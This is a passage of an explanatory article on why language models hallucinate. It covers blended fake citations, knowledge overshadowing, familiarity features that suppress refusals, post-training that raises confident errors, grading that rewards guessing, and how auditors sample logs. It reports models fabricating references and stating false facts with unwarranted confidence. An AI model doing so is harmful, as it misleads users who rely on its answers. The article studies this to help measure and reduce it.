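Slots also depend on one another because a model writes from left to right, and everything already in the text affects what comes next. The probability of a whole answer is

$$P(\text{year}) \times P(\text{city} \mid \text{year}) \times P(\text{teacher} \mid \text{year, city}) \times P(\text{opera} \mid \text{year, city, teacher})$$

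where the bar means "given". Once "Bergamo" is in the text, it raises the scores of teachers who worked near Bergamo, just as it would if it were true.

Suppose the model names the right teacher 90% of the time when it has named the right city, and 50% of the time when it has named the wrong one. It still names the right teacher 70% of the time overall, and the chance that all four details are right rises from 10.5% to 13.5%. But it now gets the teacher wrong five times as often after a wrong city as after a right one, so an auditor who finds one error in an answer should expect more.

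This kind of steering would also explain why composites are so coherent. Vincenzo Lavigna and the 1819 debut are both wrong, but they fit the errors that came before them. Lavigna taught in Milan, which is close to Bergamo and far from Udine. A debut in 1819 suits a composer born in 1792, whereas the real Tarvisi would have been about 16.

A model that gets an early detail right can still get later ones wrong. Chen and colleagues used a reference format that listed the title before the authors, and the figures for Qwen2.5-32B imply that at most 35% of the references with the right title also had the right authors. Every model they tested was least accurate on authors, perhaps because an author list contains several names to get right.

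### Invented references with real parts

References are a good place to look for blending because a checker can look up each part separately. Qwen2.5-32B got the title right in 45.8% of references and the authors right in only 16.0%, so at least 29.8% of its references must have combined a real title with a wrong list of authors. Some of these lists may have been nearly right, with one co-author left out.

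The pattern goes back to early chatbots. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, checked 636 references in short papers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They classed 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's as invented. Only 2% of the invented journal articles named a journal that does not exist, but for invented book chapters, the book was also invented 57% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 19% with GPT-4. The slot account could explain this difference. A leading journal's name appears in thousands of references, so the journal slot has a strong real candidate, whereas the title of an edited book is often a rare fact itself.

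*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) examined 100 references that the detection company GPTZero had flagged as probable hallucinations in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. One reference listed a real 2020 paper's authors under a different title, with the wrong volume and page numbers. Another cited a real paper but left out two of its authors, added someone else and named the wrong conference.

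Ansari classified 27 of the 100 as mixtures of real and invented elements, and 66 as total fabrications that overlap with no real work. The 66 are weaker evidence against blending than they seem, because they include invented papers attributed to real journals and conference proceedings, which would be partly borrowed under the slot account. Ansari did all the coding alone and accepts that the boundary between the two categories can be unclear. One supposed fabrication had also appeared in an early version of another preprint, so a model may have copied it.

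A third of the 100 references had a working identifier that belonged to a different paper. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025) found that 21 of the 33 DOIs GPT-4o gave for invented references led to real but unrelated articles. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York court sanctioned lawyers in 2023 for filing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. One of those opinions also had the docket number of one case and the page reference of another.

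Many of these matches could be coincidences. Courts and preprint servers number their documents in sequence, so almost any plausible number belongs to a real document. If a model took a number from a neighbouring item, that number should lead to a related document, and most of these numbers did not.

*Utilizing artificial intelligence in academic writing* checked 25 references that ChatGPT-4 supplied for a review of fertility preservation. One reference credited three real researchers in the field with an article that does not exist, and gave the DOI of a different article on fertility preservation. A randomly generated DOI would be unlikely to match an article on such a narrow subject. Another 12 references had a correct title but other details were invented. *AI misuse of retracted literature* (2025) found that even the few titles ChatGPT invented were incomplete or slightly altered versions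 of real ones.

Zhao and colleagues named three recurring patterns in their sample: "author bricolage", "venue laundering" and "title drift". In each, the individual fields look right but the combination does not exist. They did not count how often each pattern occurred.

Researchers have therefore observed blended outputs directly and repeatedly. However, none of these studies traced a wrong detail back to a training document, so the claim that a model took it from a particular related item is still an inference.

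### Which wrong answers appear

If related facts supply the wrong details, well-known things and things associated with the subject should turn up in errors more often than others. Ni and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 and five open models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, using 26,430 questions about who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. They compared each wrong answer with the right one on popularity, measured in Wikipedia sitelinks, and on how often each co-occurred with the subject.

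In GPT-3.5's errors, roughly 40–70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the right one, depending on the type of question, and 20–40% appeared with the subject in more Wikipedia articles. One kind of error is to name a better-known director, and the other is to name someone connected with the film, such as its producer. The separate results are less uniform:

| | Film directors | Song performers | Players' birthplaces |
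|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: share of answers right | 94% | 72% | 35% |
| GPT-3.5 errors: median sitelinks of the right answer | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| GPT-3.5 errors: median sitelinks of the wrong answer | 5 | 39 | 186 |
| Open models: wrong answer more popular | 48–64% | 44–60% | 69–79% |
| Open models: wrong answer co-occurs more | 5–10% | 9–16% | 33–47% |

The birthplace results support the popularity account well. GPT-3.5 replaced fairly well-known cities with much better-known ones. It repeated cities so often that only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct, compared with about 80% for films and songs. Part of that gap must arise because the model made far more errors about birthplaces and because there are fewer plausible cities than directors.

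The evidence is weak for films and songs. If wrong answers were drawn at random from the same pool as right ones, about half would be more popular than the right answer, and the open models' figures are close to half. GPT-3.5's wrong directors were much less popular than the right ones. It made few errors on films, so those errors may be unusual cases where the famous candidates did not fit.

Association with the subject explains even less of the open models' errors on films and songs. The models' typical wrong answer appeared with the subject in at most one Wikipedia article. Such an answer is of the right type but seems to have little to do with the particular film or song. Ni and colleagues describe all these results as correlational.

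### When a common fact displaces a rare one

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on artificial statements to look for a causal effect. They built two groups of statements that shared most of their wording but differed in a few words and in their endings. In their illustration, "Happy New Year" is much more frequent in training than "Happy Groundhog Day", so a model given "Happy Groundhog" may continue with "Year". They call this *knowledge overshadowing*.

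They measured it with a relative hallucination rate, *R*, which is how often the common ending follows the rare prompt, divided by how often it follows its own prompt. If "Year" follows 30% of the Groundhog prompts and 90% of the New Year prompts, *R* is 0.33. They then varied three quantities one at a time and fitted a formula to each:

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}, \qquad R(L) = \beta \log\frac{L}{L_c}, \qquad R(S) = \gamma \log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

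The Greek letters and the quantities with a subscript *c* are constants fitted to the data.

*P* is relative popularity, the number of common statements for each rare one, which ranged from 2 to 100. Because the formula is logarithmic, every doubling of *P* adds the same amount to *R*, so going from 2 to 4 raises *R* as much as going from 50 to 100. A rare fact can therefore be at risk even when the competing fact isn't vastly more common. The formula can only hold over a limited range, since a rate can't keep rising forever.

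*L*, the relative length, is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of its distinctive part. Zhang and colleagues measure length in tokens, but this example uses words. In "Anselmo Tarvisi was born in", two of the five words are distinctive, so *L* is 2.5. In "The Italian opera composer Anselmo Tarvisi was born in", *L* is 4.5. According to the law, the longer prompt makes a borrowed birthplace more likely, even though it contains more true information, because more of its wording also fits other composers.

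*S* is the size of the model, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, and larger models substituted the common ending more often. Smith and colleagues found that larger models recall more references, including less-cited ones, but the two experiments measure different things. Smith and colleagues let each model choose which papers to list, while Zhang and colleagues set up a direct contest between two nearly identical prompts. Zhang and colleagues also compared sizes across several model families, so differences in design may have contributed to their result. Neither experiment shows whether a larger model would be more likely to give Tarvisi another composer's birthplace.

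Zhang and colleagues tested their formulas from the artificial data by using them to predict the results of fine-tuning existing models on made-up facts in ordinary language. The average relative error was 8.0%, so for an actual rate of 50% the prediction would typically be off by about four percentage points. This is the best evidence here that frequency causes substitution, but the researchers wrote the competing facts to resemble each other closely. They say they cannot measure the popularity of real-world knowledge accurately enough to test the formulas on it.

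Individual cases from deployed models look similar. Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote the paper *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, and it named Kaplan, who wrote a much better-known paper on scaling laws. The words "scaling laws" fit both papers, and the rest of the title, which fits only the first, evidently had too little influence on the answer.

### When the right answer is present but loses

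In the overshadowing experiments, the rare fact was in the training data, so the model may have retained it. Zhang and colleagues tried to recover such facts during decoding. Their method hides the prompt's distinctive words, records what the model predicts without them, and favours the candidates that those words make more likely.

For Tarvisi, the original prompt gave Bergamo 57%, Naples 35% and Udine 8%. Suppose that hiding his name changes these to 60%, 38% and 2%. Including the name then slightly lowers the probabilities of Bergamo and Naples but makes Udine four times as likely, so the method would choose Udine. On a test set built by Zhang and colleagues, the method raised Mistral-7B's share of right answers from 21.6% to 49.5%. The method can work only if the model still has some association between the distinctive words and the right answer.

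Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for that connection directly in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. They gave 500 factual questions to each of eight open models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, and studied the cases in which the first token of the right answer did not rank highest. A transformer processes each token through a stack of layers, and researchers can estimate which answer ranks highest at the intermediate layers. Ruscio and Thompson called an answer *readable* if its first token scored higher in the middle layers than up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same kind.

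The right answer was readable in 23.2–42.5% of failures, depending on the model and on which of three reading methods was used. With eight decoys, chance would give about 11%, and a control method trained on random labels gave 10.0–14.9%. The answer was readable by all three methods in only 9.8–16.0% of failures. So the right answer often leaves a detectable trace that doesn't reach the output, but the methods differ on which answers these are.

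The model's output depends on the *selection margin*, the score of the right token minus the score of its strongest competitor. In the earlier example, Udine scored 0.0 and Bergamo 2.0, so Udine's margin was −2.0. Part of the margin comes from a general preference for some tokens over others, whatever the question. This preference favoured the wrong token in 67–82% of failures and tended to be stronger for common tokens. Some bias of this kind is inevitable because Ruscio and Thompson took the competitor from the tokens that had already won. When they removed the part of the model's internal state associated with token frequency, they recovered the right first token in only 1.7–5.4% of failures. The right answers mostly lost because they had too little support of their own.

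Raising that support was much more effective. When Ruscio and Thompson increased it to the level typical of the model's successful answers, the right first token ranked first in 83–92% of failures. A random change of the same size almost never had this effect. But the experimenter must know the right answer to make this intervention, so it can't show that the model had retained the fact. Readable answers were no easier to repair than unreadable ones.

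Even with this repair, the full answer was right in only 30–38% of the original failures. Many names begin alike, so a right first token can still lead to the wrong person. If Tarvisi's teacher had been called Giovanni, a model forced to begin with "Giovanni" could easily have continued with "Simone Mayr", giving the name of Donizetti's teacher. The repair result is the closest these experiments come to testing how an early token steers later ones, and it suggests that one right token often isn't enough to prevent a composite.

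Rewording the question, as Kim and colleagues propose, gives clearer evidence that a model has retained a fact. Ruscio and Thompson tried four prompt formats and found questions that a model answered correctly in one format but not in another. They then copied the internal state from the successful prompt into the failing one, about three-quarters of the way through the layers. The model then produced the right first token in 56–89% of cases, compared with 0–12% when they copied the state from a different question. However, only 18 to 45 of the 500 questions they searched were suitable for each model, so this describes a small minority of failures.

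Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, studied the same kind of fact in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. At the model's best-performing layer, the right token ranked first in 31% of failed attempts and 78% of successful ones. In most failures the model apparently never retrieved the fact, although in some the right answer rose in the middle layers and later layers suppressed it. Wrong outputs tended to appear as guesses in the earliest layers, whereas right answers usually emerged around layer 20 of 32. This fits the idea that the type of question suggests a default answer, which the model gives unless something more specific displaces it. However, only about half of the sampled errors were wrong names, and the rest were irrelevant text or expressions of uncertainty.

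A model can therefore give a composite answer even when it has retained the fact. Sometimes it produces a competing answer instead, and sometimes it gives the correct answer under one wording of the question but not another. But neither team selected questions by how many training documents stated the answer, and their models had at most 14 billion parameters. For a fact like Tarvisi's birthplace, which appears in a single book, the model may well have no usable trace of the answer. A wrong answer in a sampling log doesn't show whether the model lacked the fact or retained it but failed to produce it.

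## Why the wrong answer sounds certain

A model that can't produce Anselmo Tarvisi's correct birthplace often names a city without hedging, and sometimes gives that city a high probability. Researchers have proposed three causes. Recognising a name may suppress a refusal that the model would otherwise give. Post-training may concentrate probability on one answer, whether or not it is right. Developers may also grade models in a way that rewards guessing.

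### When a familiar name switches off a refusal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without conversation formatting, and it continued with pickleball. The name was unfamiliar, but a sentence that begins this way nearly always names a sport. When they asked the same question as a user would, the model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of such a person.

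To see what produced the apology, the researchers built a replacement model that imitates the original's computations with 30 million *features*, components that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. They could then trace how features influenced each other during a single reply. In the Batkin case, features related to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. The "can't answer" features got their input from features that respond to almost any user's question, which suggests that this model refuses by default. Features that respond to unfamiliar names strengthened the refusal.

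Michael Jordan's name activated a different group of features, which responds to known people and answers. This group suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball". When the researchers switched on the same group for Batkin, the model stopped refusing and named a seemingly random sport. When they turned it down for Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

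This mechanism goes wrong when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. The answer is a small composite of a real researcher and a real paper from the same field. When asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study, the model declined to answer. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the known-answer features, and when the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined the Karpathy question too. If this is how such errors usually arise, a model might decline a question about Tarvisi, who appears in one book, but answer wrongly about a composer with a few hundred mentions.

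These are selected cases. Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, and switching on the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question. Lindsey and colleagues conclude they have found only part of the mechanism.

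Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B, using many more names. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. They gave each feature a separation score, the share of known names that activate it minus the share of unknown names that do. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. The best features worked for all four types of name. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

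Boosting the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama. The boosts were about twice the size of the model's whole internal state at that layer. The researchers had found these features in the base model, so post-training seems to have attached refusal to a recognition signal that was already there. The signal also affects recall. When the unknown-name feature is active, the parts of the network that fetch facts about a name attend less to that name.

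### Models with a different default

Some models do not refuse by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions, including 153 obscure ones that its training data probably covered, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars. The model refused 147 questions, all about things that happened after its training data ended. It answered every obscure question and got about two-thirds of them wrong. This model apparently refuses when a question contains a recent date, not when the subject is unfamiliar. Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, refused 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions that it did not answer correctly. Kazei attributes the difference to post-training, and notes that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions that it had been answering confidently but wrongly.

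Kazei also pushed Qwen's internal state towards and away from refusal, using 30 questions it had answered wrongly, 30 it had refused and 30 it had answered correctly. A push towards refusal made 97% of the wrong answers open with a typical refusal phrase, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", but only 30% ended as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. An auditor therefore can't tell from a reply's first words whether the model abstained. A strong push away from refusal left 93% of correct answers correct, but it turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers and did not uncover hidden knowledge.

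*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) found that two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, still claimed to recognise a specific person for 14–20% of invented names. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) describes a sharp divide between models that often decline to discuss unfamiliar people and "fluent hallucinators" that always supply a confident biography.

A model can also answer a question about a name even when its activations contain a signal that the name is unfamiliar. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested Bielik, a family of Polish models. A simple classifier using their activations could separate famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, yet the models wrote fluent biographies of the invented athletes. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports a similar gap in Llama 3.1 8B, which represents whether a question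 has an answer separately from its tendency to abstain.

Developers could use the unfamiliarity signal to make a model abstain or run a search. But obscure real people and invented ones got similar scores in the Bielik study, so such a filter would treat Tarvisi much like an invented composer. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that these filters abstain more often on little-known subjects, which would leave some users with fewer answers. The filter also can't catch the Karpathy error, because the name in that question is familiar.

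In *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that wrong answers are hard to detect when they draw on real associations with the subject, because the model's internal processing then resembles correct recall. Wrong answers with no connection to the subject produce different internal patterns and are easier to detect. The researchers conclude that the model's internal states reflect patterns of recall and do not encode truth.

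Fame on its own is a poor predictor of these errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions with competing scientists as candidate answers. The models erred less when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, which is the opposite of what a simple preference for famous names would produce. In one Claude setting, the hallucination rate was 17.4% in those cases and 34.2% in the others. The paper attributes the errors to specific associations, such as a scientist's link to an institution or an award. Karpathy's link to deep learning would be one such association. Models' greater knowledge of famous scientists may also help them rule those candidates out.

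### How post-training raises the probability of wrong answers

Familiarity may explain why a model answers, but it doesn't explain why a wrong answer gets a probability close to 1. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured this by comparing five base models with their post-trained versions. They used 22,267 questions: 12,509 from PopQA, which someone generated from Wikidata entries, and 9,758 from TriviaQA, which trivia enthusiasts wrote. Decoding was greedy. They called an answer confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95, using the geometric mean:

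$$\bar p = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n\right)^{1/n}$$

Like the simple average described earlier, this measure can make an answer look more certain than it is. A five-token name still counts as confident if its first token has a probability of only 0.81 and the other four have 0.99 each.

Confident errors rose 10 to 35 times after post-training. The counts for Mistral-7B are typical:

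| Mistral-7B answers | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 2,378 | 4,133 |
| Confident and wrong | 97 | 1,366 |
| Less confident and right | 9,256 | 5,125 |
| Less confident and wrong | 10,525 | 11,605 |

Confident errors became 14 times as common, while confident right answers became 1.7 times as common. The share of confident answers that were wrong rose from 3.9% in the base model, which is about what good calibration would produce, to 24.8% in the post-trained model. Even so, about nine in ten of its errors fell below the 0.95 threshold.

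Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors from the five post-trained models and confirmed that 493 were wrong. In one, a substitution of the kind described earlier, a model credited *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold* to Ian Fleming instead of John le Carré, another famous British spy novelist.

Confident errors rise at least tenfold after post-training in every version of the figures, but the exact size of the increase is less certain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. A breakdown by question set gives Mistral-7B 63 confident errors before post-training and 1,630 after, instead of 97 and 1,366. It also shows accuracy rising after post-training, whereas the main table shows it falling. For Qwen3-8B, the increase in confident errors is 35-fold in the main table and tenfold in the breakdown.

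### The effect of the prompt format

Base models and chat models normally get differently formatted prompts, so part of the increase might come from the format. Huang and colleagues therefore also tested three post-trained models without the chat formatting:

| Confident errors | Base model | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format | Share of the rise that remains with a plain prompt |
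|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 | 34% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 | 15% |

The last column is calculated from the other three. Huang and colleagues write that changes to the model's weights explain most of the rise, but by their own counts this is true only of Mistral-7B, and by a small margin. For the other two models, most of the rise disappears with the chat format.

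The plain prompts also differed slightly, because the base models saw an instruction and two worked examples before each question, while the post-trained models saw only the question. Post-training may also contribute to the part that depends on the chat format, since it teaches a model how to respond to that format. Separating the effects of post-training and format would have required testing base models with chat prompts as well. The table does show that an auditor can change the number of confident errors severalfold by changing the prompt format.

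### Which stage of training does it

The Tülu 3 models, built on Llama 3.1 8B, have a public version from each stage of post-training. Huang and colleagues counted 63 confident errors in the base model and 258 after *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The count rose to 621 after training on preferences and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Confident right answers also rose, from 6.5% of questions to 24.6%, but the share of confident answers that were wrong went from 4% to 13%.

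In another series, confident errors fell to 13 after supervised fine-tuning, apparently because the model had started answering in full sentences. Ordinary words such as "the" and "official" have plausible alternatives, so they lowered the average probability. When the threshold was 0.80 instead of 0.95, the same model had 1,473 confident errors and its base model had 1,341. Average token probabilities are therefore hard to compare between models that phrase their answers differently.

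The preference stage used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss for a pair is

$$-\ln \sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

where σ is the S-shaped function used earlier for recall, β is a constant, and Δ measures how far training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so training always has some reason to push the two answers further apart. Suppose the preferred answer about Tarvisi says "Bergamo" and the rejected one hedges. DPO will favour the first even if the model has no information about the birthplace. Huang and colleagues argue that the resulting certainty carries over to other questions.

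The push weakens quickly, however, because it is proportional to σ(−βΔ), which falls from 0.5 when training starts to 0.018 once βΔ reaches 4. When Huang and colleagues gave Mistral-7B extra DPO training, its confident errors rose from 1,615 to only 1,630 after one pass through the data, but to 2,409 after eight. With a version of DPO that capped the separation between answers, the count after eight passes was 1,559. This is good evidence that prolonged DPO can produce confident errors.

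### Where the right answer ranked

A confident error could hide a right answer that nearly won. To check, Huang and colleagues took 500 confident errors from each of two models and ranked the first token of the right answer against the rest of the vocabulary:

| Rank of the right answer's first token | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, median rank | 42 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B, share in the top ten | 31% | 62% |
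| Qwen-8B, median rank | 16 | 5 |
| Qwen-8B, share in the top ten | 43% | 72% |

On the better-known facts in TriviaQA, the right answer was often a strong alternative to the wrong one. On PopQA's rarer facts it was usually far behind, and in Mistral-7B it fell outside the top 100 in about a third of cases. The paper describes the right answer as "suppressed", but its data don't show that post-training pushed it down. The right token ranked first in 3.8% of the post-trained model's confident errors and in 4.1% of the base model's. The simpler reading is that the model had learned little about these facts before post-training, and post-training made it more certain of the answers it gave instead.

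On PopQA, the rate of confident errors peaked for subjects with between 10 and 10,000 Wikipedia views a month, which Huang and colleagues call the middle-to-long tail. That would fit the familiarity account, in which the riskiest names for a model are those that appeared in its training data but that it learned little about. The evidence is only suggestive, because page views are a poor measure of how often obscure names occur in training data.

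All ten models in the main comparison have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, so the tenfold increase may not apply to the much larger models that most people now use. The prompts also limited the models to naming the answer, which left little room to express doubt. The experiment shows how post-training changes probabilities, but it provides little evidence about how often a chat model would express doubt if the prompt allowed it.

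### Grading that never rewards "I don't know"

Post-training need not make a model overconfident, yet developers keep producing models that guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers try to do well on. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Guessing is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero, even for a random guess at a birthday, where *p* is 1/365.

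Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its marking scheme may rank an abstention below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They add that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model still gains by guessing when its search finds nothing.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If the penalty is *k*, an answer earns on average

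$$p - (1-p)k$$

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence *t*, set *k*/(1 + *k*) equal to *t* and solve for the penalty:

$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this case, but by their formula a penalty of 2 gives a threshold of two-thirds.) Suppose a calibrated model gives Bergamo a probability of 57%, as in the earlier example. With a penalty of 3, answering would score 0.57 − 0.43 × 3 = −0.72 points on average, so the model should abstain. At 80% confidence, it would score 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20, so it should answer. With *t* = 0.5, the penalty is 1, and answering Bergamo at 57% confidence would score 0.14 points on average, so the model should answer.

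Kalai and colleagues want each question to include the threshold and the penalty, so that one model can adapt to different levels of risk. They also want these rules in the main benchmarks, because they expect a few separate hallucination tests to have little influence beside hundreds that reward guessing. An auditor could then raise the threshold *t* and check whether the model abstains more.

The rule works only if the model's confidence is reasonably accurate. The post-trained Mistral-7B gave some answers an average probability of at least 0.95, and about 75% of those were correct. On a test with *t* = 0.9 and a penalty of 9, those answers would seem worth giving, but they would lose about 1.5 points each on average. Penalties might still help by giving developers a reason to correct the overconfidence.

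The arithmetic of the grading argument is sound, but Kalai and colleagues did not test whether changing the grading changes a model's errors. Grading a finished model doesn't alter it, so the effect has to come through developers, who choose training methods and model versions partly by their scores. Confident errors rose during Tülu 3's reinforcement learning, which is consistent with the argument, but that stage changed other things besides the incentive to guess.

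### Models that have learned to abstain

Kalai and colleagues report how two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, performed on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The results show how much a score can leave out. The last three rows below apply different penalties to those results.

| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
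| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Abstained | 1 | 52 |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −201 | −56 |

o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy alone, but any penalty above about 0.04 points per error puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. The newer model gave 49 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and only two fewer right ones, so it seems to have abstained mostly where it would have been wrong. The models differ in more than their training to abstain, so the comparison doesn't establish which difference was responsible, but it does show that a model can avoid most of these errors while giving almost as many right answers. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was still wrong more often than right, so with a penalty of 1 or 3 points per error it would score below a model that always abstained.

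Newer models have improved further. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. Its net score runs from −100 to 100. A score of 0 means equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and there is no penalty for abstaining. Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0 when it launched the benchmark in November 2025. In early results described in The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models had a positive score, and the leader scored 13. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy. This change lowers most models' scores, so it can't explain the improvement.

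Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which it defines as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial answers} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer fully correctly, so right answers are left out. Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting have the lowest rates, both 4%. By the same formula, and assuming no partial answers, o4-mini's rate on SimpleQA is 99% and gpt-5-thinking-mini's is 33%. Kalai and colleagues report hallucination rates of 75% and 26% because they divide by all the questions.

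A model that usually abstains can have a low rate even if most of its answers are false. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model by current standards, comes next with 8%. Suppose a model with that rate got 5% of all questions right. It would get 8% of the other 95% wrong, or 7.6% of the total, so it would give more false answers than correct ones.

A model with a high score can still have a high rate of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't get right. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model on this test, failed to answer 21% of the questions correctly. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, its figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of that 21%. It therefore still tends to answer when it lacks the fact, although it lacks the fact much less often than earlier models did.

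Some grading has begun to change in the way Kalai and colleagues proposed. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, lists the weights in version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's general model ranking. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total, and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) counts for 5%. Suppose a model gets half the questions right, gets 10% wrong and abstains on the rest. If the ranking adds the weighted scores, replacing a few abstentions with guesses would raise the model's total only if more than about 56% of the guesses were right.

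## Drawing a sample of outputs and sorting it by task type

To estimate how often users get answers like the one about Anselmo Tarvisi, an auditor needs to sample outputs from a log. Two careful auditors can get quite different error rates for the same model if they draw their samples differently.

The auditor first states the question and chooses a log, then records the same fields for every output and removes personal data. The auditor then defines the task types, labels each prompt by type, and samples a fixed number of outputs from each type. The labels should be final before anyone checks whether an answer is right.

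An audit needs a more specific question than "How often does the model hallucinate?" A better one would be what share of the replies the assistant gave its users in November, with web search off, contained a false detail stated without a hedge, and how that share varied by task type. This specifies the period, the search setting, what counts as "confident", and the unit, a reply. The choice of unit can change the result greatly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a report on the testing of two new models, gives both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of replies with at least one wrong claim. If every reply contained 20 claims, one of them wrong, the first figure would be 5% and the second 100%.

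### Choosing the log

Measuring how often users meet an error requires a random sample of real traffic, and the result applies only to the traffic sampled. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic drew about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations from a fixed window in April and May for each of two outside research teams. It left out its Team, Enterprise and API customers, so the samples can't show how businesses use the model. A third team studied conversations with the coding tool Claude Code, all from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

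Most outside auditors have to use public collections of chats, which lean towards casual use according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). These collections also differ from one another. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compared Claude.ai traffic with two of them, WildChat and LMSYS-1M-Chat, and found that coding made up 15–25% of conversations in all three. But WildChat had many requests to write prompts for image generators, and LMSYS-1M-Chat had more conversations in which people were testing a model's limits. An auditor could still use either collection to estimate the error rate within a task type, but its mix of task types would not match that of most products.

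A sample can come from representative traffic, conversations that users have flagged as wrong, or prompts chosen because mistakes would have serious consequences. OpenAI uses all three. Its main set represents ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts. Another contains conversations, with identifying details removed, in which users of earlier models had flagged factual errors. The third contains difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. OpenAI warns that error rates on these sets do not show how common errors are in ordinary use, because it selected prompts on which a model was likely to fail. The warning applies to the main set too, since it leaves out conversations that depend less on facts, such as requests for a poem or help with a spreadsheet.

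High-stakes sets are usually small and designed by hand. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* describes one with ten questions in each of five categories: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Researchers put them to five chatbots in February 2025, and two experts rated 49.6% of the responses as problematic. The researchers had picked questions prone to misinformation, so that rate doesn't apply to health answers in general, but the chatbots can be compared fairly because all five got the same questions.

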